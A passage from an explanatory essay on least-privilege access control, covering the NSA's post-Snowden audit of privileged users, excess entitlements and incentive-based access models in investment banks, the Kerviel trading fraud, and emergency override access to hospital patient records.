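| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | The number rose |
| Fewer people moving data on removable media | Not effective | The number rose |

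The report was originally secret. Before the government released it in 2017, reviewers blacked out the number of users at every stage, so the public version shows that the totals rose but not the starting figures or the size of the increase.

The new administration model divided administrators into tiers and tied each tier's access to its tasks. This is a sensible way to apply least privilege to people whose work is hard to predict, because an administrator who resets passwords doesn't need the same rights as one who runs the core network. The NSA reported the model complete in December 2014 and issued a full policy on privileged access in January 2016. The auditors judged the model effective after confirming that it and the policy existed and defined the different levels. This shows that the NSA had drawn up suitable categories, but is weaker evidence that each person's rights matched their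 category.

Two-person control means that nobody enters a data center or machine room alone. The auditors found that staff followed consistent procedures for authorizing entry, but that server racks and other sensitive equipment inside were unlocked at three of the four sites, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. They also judged supervision inside the rooms insufficient. Requiring two people to enter together is a good defense against someone slipping in to remove a disk, but a much weaker one if one of them can open a rack while the other is busy. The measure would have done little to prevent Snowden's downloads, since he collected the files over the network.

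Two-stage login requires an administrator to prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a physical card. This makes a borrowed or stolen password much less useful. The NSA introduced it for some of its highest-risk administrators, but officials told the auditors that they had not followed a formal process in deciding whom to include first. The agency generally accepted the auditors' recommendations, but its plan for extending two-stage login still left out some system and network administrators, and the auditors asked it to reconsider.

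### Taking rights away and handing them back

The NSA began reducing its number of privileged users without knowing how many it had. In June 2013, shortly after the leak, it gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a figure from a manually kept spreadsheet. When the auditors asked for the spreadsheet, officials said they no longer had it. They couldn't document the starting number or the agency's target, or show how many people had lost privileged access.

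The auditors reconstructed what they could, largely from interviews and old e-mails. The NSA's deputy chief information officer told them that the agency had "arbitrarily" removed privileged access from a group of users, whose number is redacted. Between July and September 2013, those users had to e-mail a justification to the security directorate and another office to get their access back. The deputy said that officials considered each justification before restoring access. Several privileged users confirmed to the auditors that they had been through this process. Other privileged users kept their access and did not have to justify it.

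The NSA recorded the reduction as complete in July 2013, while people were still applying to have their rights restored. The exercise was useful because it gave the agency its first baseline count of privileged users. But officials reported that baseline as a reduction, and the auditors thought they should have used it as the starting point for cuts. Once people began re-enrolling, the total rose consistently through May 2016, when the auditors' timeline ended.

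Much the same happened with data transfer agents, the staff whom the NSA authorizes to move files on and off its systems with removable media. The agency's list of these agents became corrupted in the months before the leak. Officials gave the auditors an estimate of the original number but admitted that they couldn't substantiate it. In January 2014 the agency started again from zero and told everyone who wanted the authority to request it. By March it had received fewer requests than the estimated original number of agents, so officials claimed a reduction. Over the next year the number of approved agents rose.

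Such a reduction means little. Suppose an agency guesses that 5,000 people are allowed to use removable media, and 4,000 ask for permission under the new process. The agency reports a cut of 1,000. If the true starting number was 3,500, it has given access to 500 more people and has no way of knowing.

The deputy chief information officer defended the exercise by saying that its purpose was to identify and vet every data transfer agent, not to reduce their number. This aim is reasonable and arguably more important, since an agency can't supervise people it hasn't identified. But the NSA had reported to its overseers that it had completed a reduction.

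In *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, Schneier quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who suggested that the records were missing because either someone at the NSA had made them unavailable or an adversary had made them unusable to hide who else could take files. Nothing in the released audit supports sabotage, and lists that people maintain by hand easily go wrong without it. Computers usually keep their own records of who can administer them, so the NSA could presumably have rebuilt much of the list. That would have meant collecting the records from every system on a worldwide network and matching accounts to people, a large job that nobody seems to have done before the leak.

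### Changing missions or missing measurements

Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, wrote the agency's reply to the audit. He called the NSA's progress after the leak "a good news story" and said that mission requirements shifted daily with world events, so the computer systems and the people running them had to change too. He also pointed to the government's move from need to know toward need to share, and to a new computing environment that all the intelligence agencies would share. The NSA was doing most of the technical work to adapt its own systems to these changes.

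His argument explains why the agency might have needed more administrators. Building a shared computing environment while keeping the old one running takes a lot of work. While doing it, the NSA, like an on-call engineer responding to a fault, can't list in advance the permissions the work will require.

Daily changes in missions are a less convincing explanation for a total that kept rising. Some missions end, and the rights people needed for them should end too, so we would expect the number of privileged users to fall in some periods unless the overall workload was always growing. The number would also rise steadily if the agency granted access for new work and didn't remove it when old work finished. Without the redacted counts, or any record of why officials granted each right, nobody outside the agency can tell which was happening.

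The auditors blamed the lack of a plan. The NSA had chosen its measures in working groups and informal discussions that it didn't document, and it never set criteria for when a measure was complete. Staff sometimes wrote the internal report on a measure after telling overseers that the measure was complete. The agency did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, when most of the measures had supposedly been in place for at least ten months.

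Smithberger's office objected to a sentence that reported the deputy as saying the agency cared more about taking action than about assessing specific risks. It asked the auditors to describe the response as tactical or reactionary, given the urgency after the leak. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General agreed that the NSA had been reacting to an emergency but left the sentence as it was. This seems fair given the audit as a whole, because urgency is a good reason to remove access in July 2013 without a careful count, but it doesn't explain why the agency still had no reliable method of reducing the total in 2016.

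The two accounts are compatible. Smithberger gave a reason the NSA might legitimately need more privileged users, and the auditors showed that the agency had no way to check whether it needed them.

### Whether the restored rights were needed

The NSA removed people's access and made them ask for it back, which amounted to a large-scale test of who needed it. If "arbitrarily" meant anything close to "at random", the privileged users who kept their rights were a comparison group. To learn from the test, the NSA needed to record how many people lost access, how many applied to get it back, how many it refused, and what work stopped in the meantime. The released audit gives none of this information. The auditors repeatedly asked how many people had lost access, but the NSA couldn't produce the records.

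Even complete figures would have needed careful reading, because a request for access is good evidence that an administrator wants it but only moderate evidence that they need it. Asking by e-mail takes a few minutes, and an administrator can nearly always say truthfully that some future fault might require the access. Approval would be stronger evidence of need if the approvers had applied a consistent standard. The auditors recommended that the NSA develop procedures for consistent approval based on mission needs, which suggests that it didn't have them.

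The later rise is also ambiguous. Suppose a group of administrators each need a certain right about once a year, at random times. About 22 percent of them will need it within three months of losing it, and 63 percent within a year. If they apply only when they need it, the number of privileged users will keep rising long after the purge even though every request is justified. The rise should slow, however. In this example, another 23 percent of the group regain the right in the second year and only 9 percent in the third.

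The NSA's curve would therefore be informative if it were available. A rise that leveled off by 2015 would suggest that people were regaining access as real needs arose. If the rise was as fast in 2016 as in 2014, new work or lax approval would be a better explanation. The agency could have distinguished new work from lax approval by giving each restored right an expiry date and checking whether its holder had used it, at least for rights that people need often.

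The case shows that a large one-time removal won't keep access down if approvals continue and nothing expires. It can't show how much of the returning access was excessive, and it doesn't support the claim that the NSA's work required so many privileged users. The auditors recommended that the agency periodically work out how many it needed, which suggests it hadn't already done so.

### Later inspections

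When the audit became public, the NSA told FCW's *Watchdog* that it ran one of the most complicated computing environments in the world and had never stopped improving its internal controls. The agency's inspector general began publishing unclassified reports the next year. *NSA Watchdog* (Ackerman, 2018) reported that the first one described many violations of the rules for protecting computer networks. The agency still had not properly implemented two-person control of data centers, and staff were not properly scanning removable media for viruses.

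The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2018), which covered April to September of that year, repeated those findings and added others. Inspectors examined ten systems in use, and several lacked a required owner, security officer or system administrator. An agency can evidently have too many privileged users and still have systems for which nobody is clearly responsible. Another study found that poor documentation of intelligence missions had led to unauthorized access to data. This is a problem for Smithberger's argument, because access can follow a changing mission only if the mission's records are accurate.

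According to the same report, analysts across the agency routinely sent each other data by classified e-mail in ways that its procedures didn't allow. The inspector general attributed this to work that demanded quick collaboration, guidance that was ambiguous and hard to find, and a lack of enforcement. Earlier reports had recommended clearer rules and a way to enforce them, and the agency was more than 22 months late in acting on this advice.

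Some of the gaps lasted for years. *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) described a later inspector general's report that still listed two-person control and virus scanning among them. More than eight years after Snowden's leak, the NSA had also not yet acted on earlier recommendations about managing removable media. The House committee had named control of removable media as one of the simple changes that could have limited the leak.

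In September 2018 the agency had 835 open recommendations from its inspector general, 61 percent of them overdue. By September 2025 it had about 250, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), although the oldest dated from 2011. The report also summarizes an audit in which an outside accounting firm made 13 findings and rated the agency's whole information security program below the federal standard for "effective" as of May 31, 2025. The firm said managers did not consistently carry out and enforce security policies, which is close to what the Defense Department auditors had found nine years earlier.

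That rating covers far more than administrators' access, so it doesn't show whether the NSA has more or fewer privileged users than in 2016. The NSA Office of the Inspector General continues to publish a summary every six months, most recently the *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026*, published on May 29, 2026. The NSA has still not released the counts that the government blacked out of the 2016 audit.

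## Investment banks and the economics of excess access

An investment bank can lose money by giving its staff too much access or too little. It trades securities and raises capital for companies and governments. An employee who reads the plans of a client they don't work for may be able to profit from them illegally, and one who can't open a file they need may lose the bank a deal. Researchers at Dartmouth College visited retail and investment banks repeatedly to see how they managed access, and spent three weeks inside the security group of one investment bank. *Information Risk in Financial Institutions*, which Sinclair, Smith and colleagues presented at a conference in December 2007, describes what they learned.

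The bank where they spent the three weeks was a good place to attempt least privilege. Its chief information security officer told them that funding had never been much of an issue, and its staff built their own security software when they couldn't buy what they wanted. The bank still had a lot of excess access, so a tight budget can't be the whole explanation.

### How employees collect rights

Large investment banks ran thousands of applications, and each user had hundreds of entitlements. A new employee could not list the ones she would need, and usually neither could her manager. A common solution was to copy the entitlements of whoever in the department had the most. This got her working quickly, but it also gave her every entitlement her colleague had picked up over the years.

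Employees had usually picked up a lot of access, because they moved often between divisions and rarely lost their old rights. IT staff joked to the Dartmouth researchers that they could trace someone's career by looking at their entitlements. Schneier's *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (2009) reports that M. Eric Johnson, one of the researchers, could predict how long people had worked at large, formal organizations from how much access they had.

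Copying a colleague's entitlements gives a newcomer the excess she accumulated through transfers, and his own transfers then add to it. Suppose every job in a bank needs 100 entitlements, and 40 of them become useless when someone changes jobs. An employee who has moved four times and kept every entitlement holds 260, of which 160 are unneeded. A newcomer who receives a copy of her entitlements starts with the same 160 unneeded ones. If he also moves four times and keeps everything, he will hold 420, and the next newcomer may receive a copy of those.

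Often nobody was clearly responsible for preventing excess access. Many of the banks used a matrix structure, in which employees report to different managers for different projects. Staff found it hard to say who owned a file or who should approve access to it. When no manager could credibly decide, IT departments tended to grant whatever access people asked for, and they had no way of knowing when it was no longer needed.

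Some leftover access rights are dangerous only when combined with other rights. Sinclair and colleagues describe a clerk who writes checks, is promoted, and keeps his old access to help out at busy times. If his new job also lets him edit or delete the records of checks, he can steal money and hide the theft. The banks called this a toxic combination. Because the clerk still uses his old access, an audit of unused permissions would not reveal the problem.

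Broad access also takes less work because computer systems often grant access in large units. Schneier gives an example from the British tax authority, where an employee had to send government auditors a couple of thousand sample records in 2007. He copied the whole database, which covered 25 million people, because that was easier than selecting the sample. He mailed the disks, and they went missing.

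### What the 50 to 90 percent figure measures

In the field study, people told the researchers of examples in which 50 to 90 percent of those with access to a particular data store also kept access to information they no longer needed. The study's most widely repeated number is a broader version of this claim, that between 50 and 90 percent of employees have too much access.

Schneier presented this as Johnson's estimate that 50 to 90 percent of employees in large organizations are over-entitled. *A Longer Leash*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, where Johnson taught, describes it as a finding about the employees of one investment bank. Johnson may have had other grounds for the broader claim, but the 2007 paper doesn't give them.

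The difference can be large. Suppose that 200 of a bank's 10,000 employees can use a certain database, and 150 of them, which is 75 percent of the database's users but only 1.5 percent of the staff, have leftover access to something else. People also chose which examples to mention, and people tend to remember the bad cases. Even if the figure applied to all employees, it would count someone with one forgotten entitlement the same as someone with three hundred.

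Other evidence suggests that the problem was common. SecurityInfoWatch's *Risk without reward* (2008) reports on a survey of 700 IT practitioners by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which 78 percent believed people had too much access to information unrelated to their jobs. But this figure doesn't measure how much excess access people had, which could still be small.

### A review that removed too much

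The investment bank's own review of entitlements is better evidence. It covered the applications relevant to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting. Auditors checking compliance with the act treat unnecessary access as a weakness. Employees first gave up the rights they knew they didn't need, and then their managers reviewed the rest. In the first stage, employees gave up 15 percent of their access to whole applications, more than the security staff had expected. By the end, most employees had lost between 30 and 50 percent of their active entitlements.

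Some employees had lost access they needed. The review showed each employee a list of entitlements, but the descriptions were sometimes unclear or missing. An employee might not know, for example, that the green button on her screen launched an application on the list. Other applications looked unnecessary but supported ones the employee relied on.

The review therefore probably removed somewhat more than the excess access in the accounts it covered. However, some business units took little part and presumably kept excess access. The paper does not report how many rights employees later got back, so it does not show how much of the removed access they needed.

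The employees affected by these mistakes used the access regularly but didn't know they had it, a case the on-call administrator's example doesn't cover. Usage logs are a poor guide to rare needs, but they would have recorded this regular use. A bank that checked them before removing access could have avoided many of these under-grants.

Reviews like this one take a lot of managers' time. If a bank has 20,000 employees with 200 entitlements each, its managers have 4 million decisions to make. At ten seconds per decision, the review takes about 11,000 hours, or between five and six years of one person's work. A large bank can spare that much time, but ten seconds is only long enough to approve a line without understanding it. At a minute per decision, the review takes 33 years of one person's work, and the bank has to repeat it regularly.

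The results also go out of date quickly. During the review, one group of 3,000 people had 1,000 changes to its organizational structure in a few months, and 158 people in another group changed positions within weeks. The reviewers worked from a snapshot of the bank's entitlements and refreshed it only a few times, because otherwise they would have spent all their time updating it.

A bank would save some of that effort if it removed access first and waited for complaints, as the NSA did with its privileged users. Security Magazine warns that removing every unusual right will overload the help desk, and recommends asking managers to explain why each one exists. A bank can combine the approaches by removing access where a short interruption does little harm and asking managers about the rest.

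### Roles that outnumber employees

Banks hoped to avoid reviewing individual entitlements by defining roles. A role is a named bundle of entitlements for a kind of job, such as desk manager. An employee receives the bundle when she becomes a desk manager and loses it when she leaves the job. If desk managers start using a new system, the bank changes one role instead of hundreds of accounts.

One very large retail bank had just finished such a project when the researchers interviewed its security chief. A team had spent two years creating 11,000 roles to control access to nearly 22,000 applications, and the bank expected reviewing the roles to be a significant ongoing task. If each role took four hours a year to review, the work would take 44,000 hours a year, or about 22 full-time staff, which could easily be more people than were on the original team.

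A team at another firm estimated that its existing applications would require far more simple roles than the firm had employees, so it would have been better to list each person's rights directly. Merging similar roles would reduce the number, but whenever two employees with slightly different needs share a role, at least one of them gets access they don't need. A bank with a few broad roles therefore spends little on maintaining them but grants a lot of unneeded access.

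Software can propose roles by finding groups of employees with similar entitlements. Sinclair and colleagues doubted that these groups would correspond to real jobs. The software also relies on data from accounts that may already have more access than they need. If most of a department has kept access to an old billing system, the software may include that access in the department's official role.

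Even accurate roles would not have given the investment bank strict least privilege, because it planned to keep all of an employee's roles active all the time. This standing access fits the employee's job rather than her current task. In the traditional design, a user with several roles activates one at a time, so a thief who breaks into her account gets only the rights for her current task.

Defining roles also takes time from the people who earn the bank's money. Sinclair and Smith report in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* that an unnamed senior security specialist thought it ludicrous to gather managers and users to chart all the access they required. He believed that they didn't have time and that no such group could write down all the nuances of how the business worked.

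Tight rules can also drive data out of the systems that enforce them. A security manager in finance told Sinclair and Smith that he insisted on flexible, attractive applications because his users would otherwise move the data into spreadsheets and web tools. One large bank had already found much of its important data in Excel files and had to buy more software to control them. *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 people at a multinational company, notes that security decision-makers often don't see such problems, which is a reason to think that banks underestimate the cost of delayed work.

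### A price for misusing access

Johnson came to think that banks were trying to solve the wrong problem. He told the Tuck School of Business that the industry aspired to least access but that "in reality it's broken everywhere". He and Xia Zhao, an information systems specialist, designed an alternative that relies on employees' own interests. In *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives*, Zhao and Johnson (2010) used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do, to show how this approach could control both excessive and insufficient access.

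The bank first gives each employee a base level of access and announces how it will treat anything beyond that. An employee who finds a business opportunity that requires more can escalate, which means taking the extra access without waiting for approval. She then uses it for the bank's benefit or her own. Later the bank audits some escalations, penalizes misuse and rewards employees who used the access well. The bank sets the base level, audit rate, penalty and reward on the assumption that employees will do whatever benefits them most.

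Escalation lets employees override access limits in ordinary work as well as emergencies. Hospitals also let staff override limits on patient records. Schneier mentions that Intel issued "speeding tickets" to employees who broke its access rules. He thought the comparison was fitting because police rarely ticket drivers who are only slightly over the speed limit, and a good access system should also tolerate some violations by people trying to do their jobs.

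A simplified version of the game shows when an employee will behave. Let *G* be what she would gain by misusing the access, *q* the probability that an audit catches her, *F* the penalty and *R* the reward for honest use. Honest use pays her *R*. Misuse pays *G* but carries an expected penalty of *q* × *F*, so she does not misuse the access if

*R* ≥ *G* − *qF*, which is the same as *q* ≥ (*G* − *R*) / *F*.

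Suppose an analyst opens a client's file to pursue a deal worth $40,000 to the bank, which pays her 5 percent, or $2,000, if she succeeds. She could instead sell what she reads for $10,000. If the bank catches her, she loses her job and deferred bonus, worth $60,000 to her. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, misuse earns her an average of $10,000 − $6,000 = $4,000, more than the $2,000 she could earn honestly. At 15 percent, misuse earns her an average of only $1,000, so she stays honest. The break-even point is 13.3 percent.

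This assumes that she must choose between doing the deal and selling the information, but in practice she could do both. She would then keep the $2,000 unless the bank caught her and took it back, so the reward deters her only because she might lose it. The condition becomes *q*(*F* + *R*) ≥ *G*, and the bank needs a detection rate of 16.1 percent, only slightly below the 16.7 percent it would need with no reward.

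In *Towards a Game Theoretic Authorisation Model*, Salim, Reid and colleagues (2010) analyzed a similar game in which the employee has to ask for access first. They added a cost *T* for preparing the misuse, such as finding a buyer, and assumed that an employee who pays the fine keeps none of the gain. Both changes make misuse less attractive. If preparation costs the analyst $1,000, a detection rate of 10 percent is enough to deter misuse.

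| What the analyst can do (invented figures) | She stays honest if | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse access, with no reward for honesty | *qF* ≥ *G* | 16.7% |
| Either earn the reward or misuse access | *qF* + *R* ≥ *G* | 13.3% |
| Do both, losing the reward if caught | *q*(*F* + *R*) ≥ *G* | 16.1% |
| Either one, in Salim and colleagues' game | *R* ≥ (1 − *q*)*G* − *qF* − *T* | 10.0% |

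The reward is also meant to make honest employees willing to escalate. Auditors make mistakes, and if one honest escalation in 100 leads to a wrongful $60,000 penalty, each escalation costs the analyst $600 on average. With no reward she would leave the file alone, and the bank would lose its $40,000 deal. FBI and CIA officials faced much the same incentives before September 11.

By the same calculation, a bank can rely on harsh penalties only up to a point. If it kept auditing at the same rate but raised the penalty to $250,000, the average cost of wrongful punishment would rise to $2,500 per escalation. This is more than the reward, so even a careful employee who intended no misuse would stop escalating.

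### When extra access raises profit

Zhao and Johnson's analysis also showed, to their surprise, that a firm can reduce its control costs and increase its profits by giving employees more access than they need. Auditing and rewarding escalations costs money, and for some information the bank would spend more on this than it would lose by leaving access open.

Suppose 500 analysts each escalate 40 times a year to read the bank's research on public companies. The bank audits 15 percent of the 20,000 escalations at $200 each, which costs $600,000. If it includes the research in everyone's base access, it avoids that cost but expects an extra $100,000 a year in losses from misuse. Profit rises by $500,000, even if a fifth of the analysts never open a report. Finding those analysts and removing their access would save at most part of the $100,000.

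The answer changes for client files that analysts need only 2,000 times a year. Auditing 15 percent of those escalations costs $60,000. If open access to the files would add $5 million to expected losses, the bank should keep them outside the base level. The comparison is the same as for the on-call administrator, except that the cost of audits is added to the cost of waiting.

The model assumes that employees understand the odds and act in their own interest. Salim and colleagues distinguish selfish, malicious, benevolent and inadvertent insiders, but their mathematics covers only the selfish kind. Manning and Snowden weren't trying to make money from their access, so a financial penalty would have had little effect on them, and an employee who loses a laptop isn't weighing a gain against a penalty.

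Some evidence suggests that audits influence ordinary employees. *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* found that awareness of logging and audit substantially reduced people's intention to break access rules. However, the study used a factorial survey, which asks people how they would act in hypothetical situations. People who say they would follow the rules may behave differently when they face a deadline or could lose a large bonus.

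The condition for honesty also leaves out the damage to the bank. Our analyst's calculation would be the same whether her $10,000 sale cost the bank $20,000 or $300 million. A penalty can't grow in proportion to the damage, because an employee has only so much to lose. An audit after the event also can't take back a merger plan that a competitor has already seen.

Zhao and Johnson excluded a firm's most sensitive information from their scheme. Suppose that a leak of certain merger files would cost $300 million and that one escalation in 10,000 leads to a leak despite the audits. With 2,000 escalations a year, the expected loss is $60 million. If the bank required approval beforehand and each request cost $500 in delay, the total would be $1 million a year, which is worthwhile even if approval prevented only a tenth of the leaks. It is hard to decide in advance which files are sensitive enough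 to need approval, and a bank that includes too many is back to requiring approval for everything.

### The trader who knew the controls

In January 2008 Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, discovered that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had placed unauthorized bets worth more than the bank. He was supposed to profit from small price differences by buying one asset and selling a similar one, but he had faked one side of many of these paired trades to hide one-way bets. Closing his positions took three days and cost the bank €4.9 billion (about $7.2 billion at the time).

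The CFO's *Trade secrets* says Kerviel joined in 2000 in the middle office, which supports traders and checks their work, and later moved to a trading desk. SecurityInfoWatch, describing a preliminary internal investigation, says he had worked in the bank's IT department. On either account, he knew the systems meant to catch him.

It is less certain that he kept his old access. The CFO reports that he could still use his old log-ins to reach back-office systems and manipulate his trade data. According to SecurityInfoWatch, the preliminary investigation emphasized his knowledge of procedures, the log-ins he borrowed from colleagues, and the e-mails he forged to justify missing trades. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (May 2008), the summary of the bank's internal investigation, lists seven forged e-mails.

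If Kerviel did keep his old log-ins, his case strongly supports strict limits. A trader who can alter the records that others use to check him has a toxic combination of rights, like the clerk with the checks. Cancelling a few log-ins on the day he changed jobs would have taken little effort, and no legitimate trade depended on them. An incentive scheme would not have helped, because the possible loss was thousands of times larger than any penalty he could pay. A French court ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion in 2010, but an appeal court reduced the sum to €1 million in 2016 because of the bank's own failings.

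But narrower entitlements alone would probably not have stopped him. The bank could not remove his knowledge of its controls, and it would have been foolish to stop promoting people who had such knowledge. Better protection against borrowed log-ins would have helped more. A committee of the bank's board chose this remedy in February 2008, and Société Générale announced plans for biometric identification and faster work on access management.

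*SG's Kerviel report blames supervisors and accomplice* describes the bank's finding that Kerviel worked unsupervised for almost three months after his manager resigned in early 2007, and that a middle-office employee had apparently entered fictitious trades for him. A trader with such an accomplice can have false trades entered even after losing his own access to the middle office.

The case also shows the risk of replacing strict limits with audits. According to FX Markets' *Kerviel acted alone*, internal monitors raised alarms about Kerviel 93 times, and staff were too ready to accept his explanations. If each alarm had independently had a 5 percent chance of exposing him, he would have had less than a 1 percent chance of escaping all 93. The real chance per alarm must have been much smaller, or staff who had accepted one explanation were inclined to accept the next. In the model, *q*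 is the probability that someone follows an alarm through to the truth, and it can be very low even at a bank with many alarms.

The bank had too few people to follow up on alarms. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that the control departments' resources did not match the volume of trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*. International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth* reports that the internal investigators thought control staff had on the whole followed their procedures. Those procedures did not require anyone to investigate further once Kerviel had given an answer.

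The bank's bonuses may also have encouraged Kerviel to misuse his access. International Business Times reports that he received a bonus of €60,000 for 2006, asked for €600,000 for 2007 and got half of that. In the model, the reward *R* goes to employees who use their access well, but a trading bonus depends on reported profit, and unauthorized bets can produce profit for a while. When a bank can't distinguish that profit from profit on authorized trades, *R* gives traders a reason to misuse their access.

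### Access in banks since the field study

The Dartmouth researchers left while the investment bank was introducing role-management software in a few systems, so their paper can't show whether the reform lasted. Later evidence about the industry is discouraging. *Access Control In and For the Real World* (Sinclair, 2013) studied 52 people at four companies in finance, software and healthcare and called current practice "dysfunctional at best".

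Varonis, which sells tools for controlling access to data, examined 4 billion files at 56 banks, insurers and investment firms. *The 2021 Financial Data Risk Report* (2021) found that the typical financial employee could open nearly 11 million files and that a fifth of all folders were open to every employee. Varonis had a commercial interest in alarming numbers, and many of the files may have been safe to leave open. Still, nobody selects 11 million files individually to suit an employee's job. The same kind of excess now appears in cloud accounts as unused permissions.

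## Hospitals and emergency access to records

If a doctor has to wait for a patient's record, the patient may be given a drug she is allergic to. Many hospitals therefore let clinicians override the limits on patient records and expect someone to check afterwards. But in some hospitals, staff have used the override so often that nobody could check more than a small fraction of the cases.

A bank usually grants an employee access to a whole application, whereas a hospital has to decide which clinicians can see which patients' records. A ward with 30 patients and 40 staff has 1,200 pairs of clinician and patient. If ten patients go home each day and ten others take their beds, 400 pairs end and 400 begin. Software can track most of these changes from the admissions list, but it can't predict that a patient will have a heart attack during a knee operation, or that a ward doctor will ask a kidney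 specialist in the corridor for an opinion.

Residents and medical students can change departments as often as once a week, according to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011), a study of records at the University of Michigan Health System. A Norwegian doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concluded that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules and that clinicians must be able to bypass them in a crisis.

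### How an override works

An unconscious man arrives at the emergency department, and a surgeon who has never treated him searches for his record. The system finds no appointment, admission or referral connecting them, so it prompts her for a reason. She picks one from a list or types her own, and the record opens at once. The system logs both names, the time and the reason, and a privacy officer can ask her about the access later. Hospitals often call this "breaking the glass", after the glass cover on a fire alarm.

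*Fact sheet 14*, part of the guidance on Norway's code of conduct for health data, allows hospitals to give authorized users this option. Users must document their reason, and the hospital must follow up each use as a nonconformity, or departure from normal procedure. If the patient's life or health is at stake, a clinician may open information the patient has asked the hospital to block.

The override keeps part of least privilege, because the surgeon has no ordinary permission to read strangers' records and must take a deliberate step, which is logged, before she reads one. But it can't stop her from reading a record out of curiosity. It can only deter misuse, and only by people who expect someone to check the log.

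### Exceptions in the Norwegian logs

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analyzed the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on overrides. They looked at how often staff used the override and what reasons they gave, and found the uses too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives rounded figures for what appears to be the same study. Staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves, and about 45 percent of users had done so.

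Those figures may overstate how routine the override was, because they count every record and every user involved in even one override. If 20 people open each record and each has a 3.4 percent chance of needing the override, about half of all records will show at least one override, even though ordinary permissions cover more than 96 percent of accesses. Still, real emergencies are unlikely to involve half the patients and nearly half the staff.

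Either the ordinary permissions were too narrow for ordinary work, or many employees were reading records they had no legitimate reason to read. Rostad and Edsberg found support for the first explanation. The informative reasons that staff gave suggested ways the hospital could meet the same needs without an exception. But the log was huge and many of the reasons were preset or uninformative, so it was infeasible to audit the log for misuse, and nobody could say how much misuse there was.

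An override also removes the complaint that normally gets a missing permission fixed. A dietitian who can't open her patients' records would otherwise call the help desk on her first morning. If she can click through the override window instead, she can keep doing so for years, and the hospital will find out only if somebody studies the log.

### Two clicks in Buenos Aires

The Hospital Italiano in Buenos Aires studied its access log. Until July 2013, any employee with a valid login could read any patient's record there. The hospital then introduced rules based partly on interviews with its doctors. Outpatient doctors could open the records of patients they had seen in the past 180 days or were due to see, and nurses could open the records of patients on their wards. Anyone not covered by a rule could still open a record after giving a reason in a pop-up window.

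*Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, by Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, analyzed the first year, in which staff accessed records 20.5 million times. The rules covered 85 percent of these accesses. For the other 15 percent, about 3.1 million, staff had to give a reason.

Staff typed their own reason about 1.06 million times. About 52 percent of these entries were nonsense or acronyms that the researchers couldn't interpret. That isn't evidence of snooping, since a nurse with a legitimate reason may also type gibberish when rushed. Another 43 percent came from everyday work that the rules had missed, by nutrition staff, doctors handling referrals and the billing office. These employees plainly needed the broad access, and the window asking for a reason only slowed them down.

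Typed reasons became much less common in the second half of the year. Alassia and colleagues suspected that staff had learned to choose "patient under my care", which took only two clicks, and compared this to the way doctors stop reading frequent alerts. New residents start in June or July, which may also have raised the number of typed reasons early on. The system didn't check whether the patient was under the user's care, so by the end of the year the log probably contained fewer meaningless reasons and more false ones, which are harder for an auditor to spot.

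The hospital planned to add the newly discovered kinds of work to its rules, much as Barrett and colleagues recommend for repeated overrides. It would then limit ordinary access to family doctors and registered care teams, and keep an emergency button that triggered an audit by e-mail.

### The minimum necessary rule

The main American rule on health privacy, the Privacy Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), contains a version of least privilege. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit health information to the minimum necessary for the purpose, but the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) exempts "disclosures to or requests by a health care provider for treatment". American law doesn't require hospitals to use overrides.

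Not all access for treatment is exempt from the minimum necessary rule. The US health department, HHS, distinguishes disclosures, which pass information to someone outside the organization, from uses, which happen inside it. The rule doesn't apply when a surgeon asks another hospital for a patient's file, but it does apply when a nurse opens a record in her own hospital's system to treat the patient.

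The practical difference is small, because hospitals have wide discretion over internal use. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* explains that a hospital's policies must identify which classes of staff need which types of information. The policies may let doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment see entire medical records if they state this explicitly and include a justification. The hospital doesn't have to review each use, so one paragraph of policy can give a doctor treating a broken wrist access to the patient's whole record, including an unrelated psychiatric history.

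The rule restricts other staff more. A billing clerk's role may justify access to only part of a record. Policies that allow access for treatment do not cover a nurse who looks up a neighbor she isn't treating.

HHS issued a final rule amending the Privacy Rule in November 2026, nearly six years after proposing the changes, according to Alder's *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) had said that July that the rule might include a new exception to the minimum necessary standard for disclosures involving health plans that coordinate care. Such an exception would not affect which records a hospital lets its own clinicians open.

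### An e-mail on the same night

If the law lets a hospital give its staff broad access to records, patients' privacy depends heavily on whether later review restrains them. The best direct evidence is a trial at a large American academic medical center, reported in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022, *JAMA Network Open*).

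From January to July 2018, the center's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had, without permission, opened the record of a patient they weren't treating. The center e-mailed 219 of them on the night they were flagged, telling them that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorized access violates privacy. It did not contact the other 225, and it disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

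| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |

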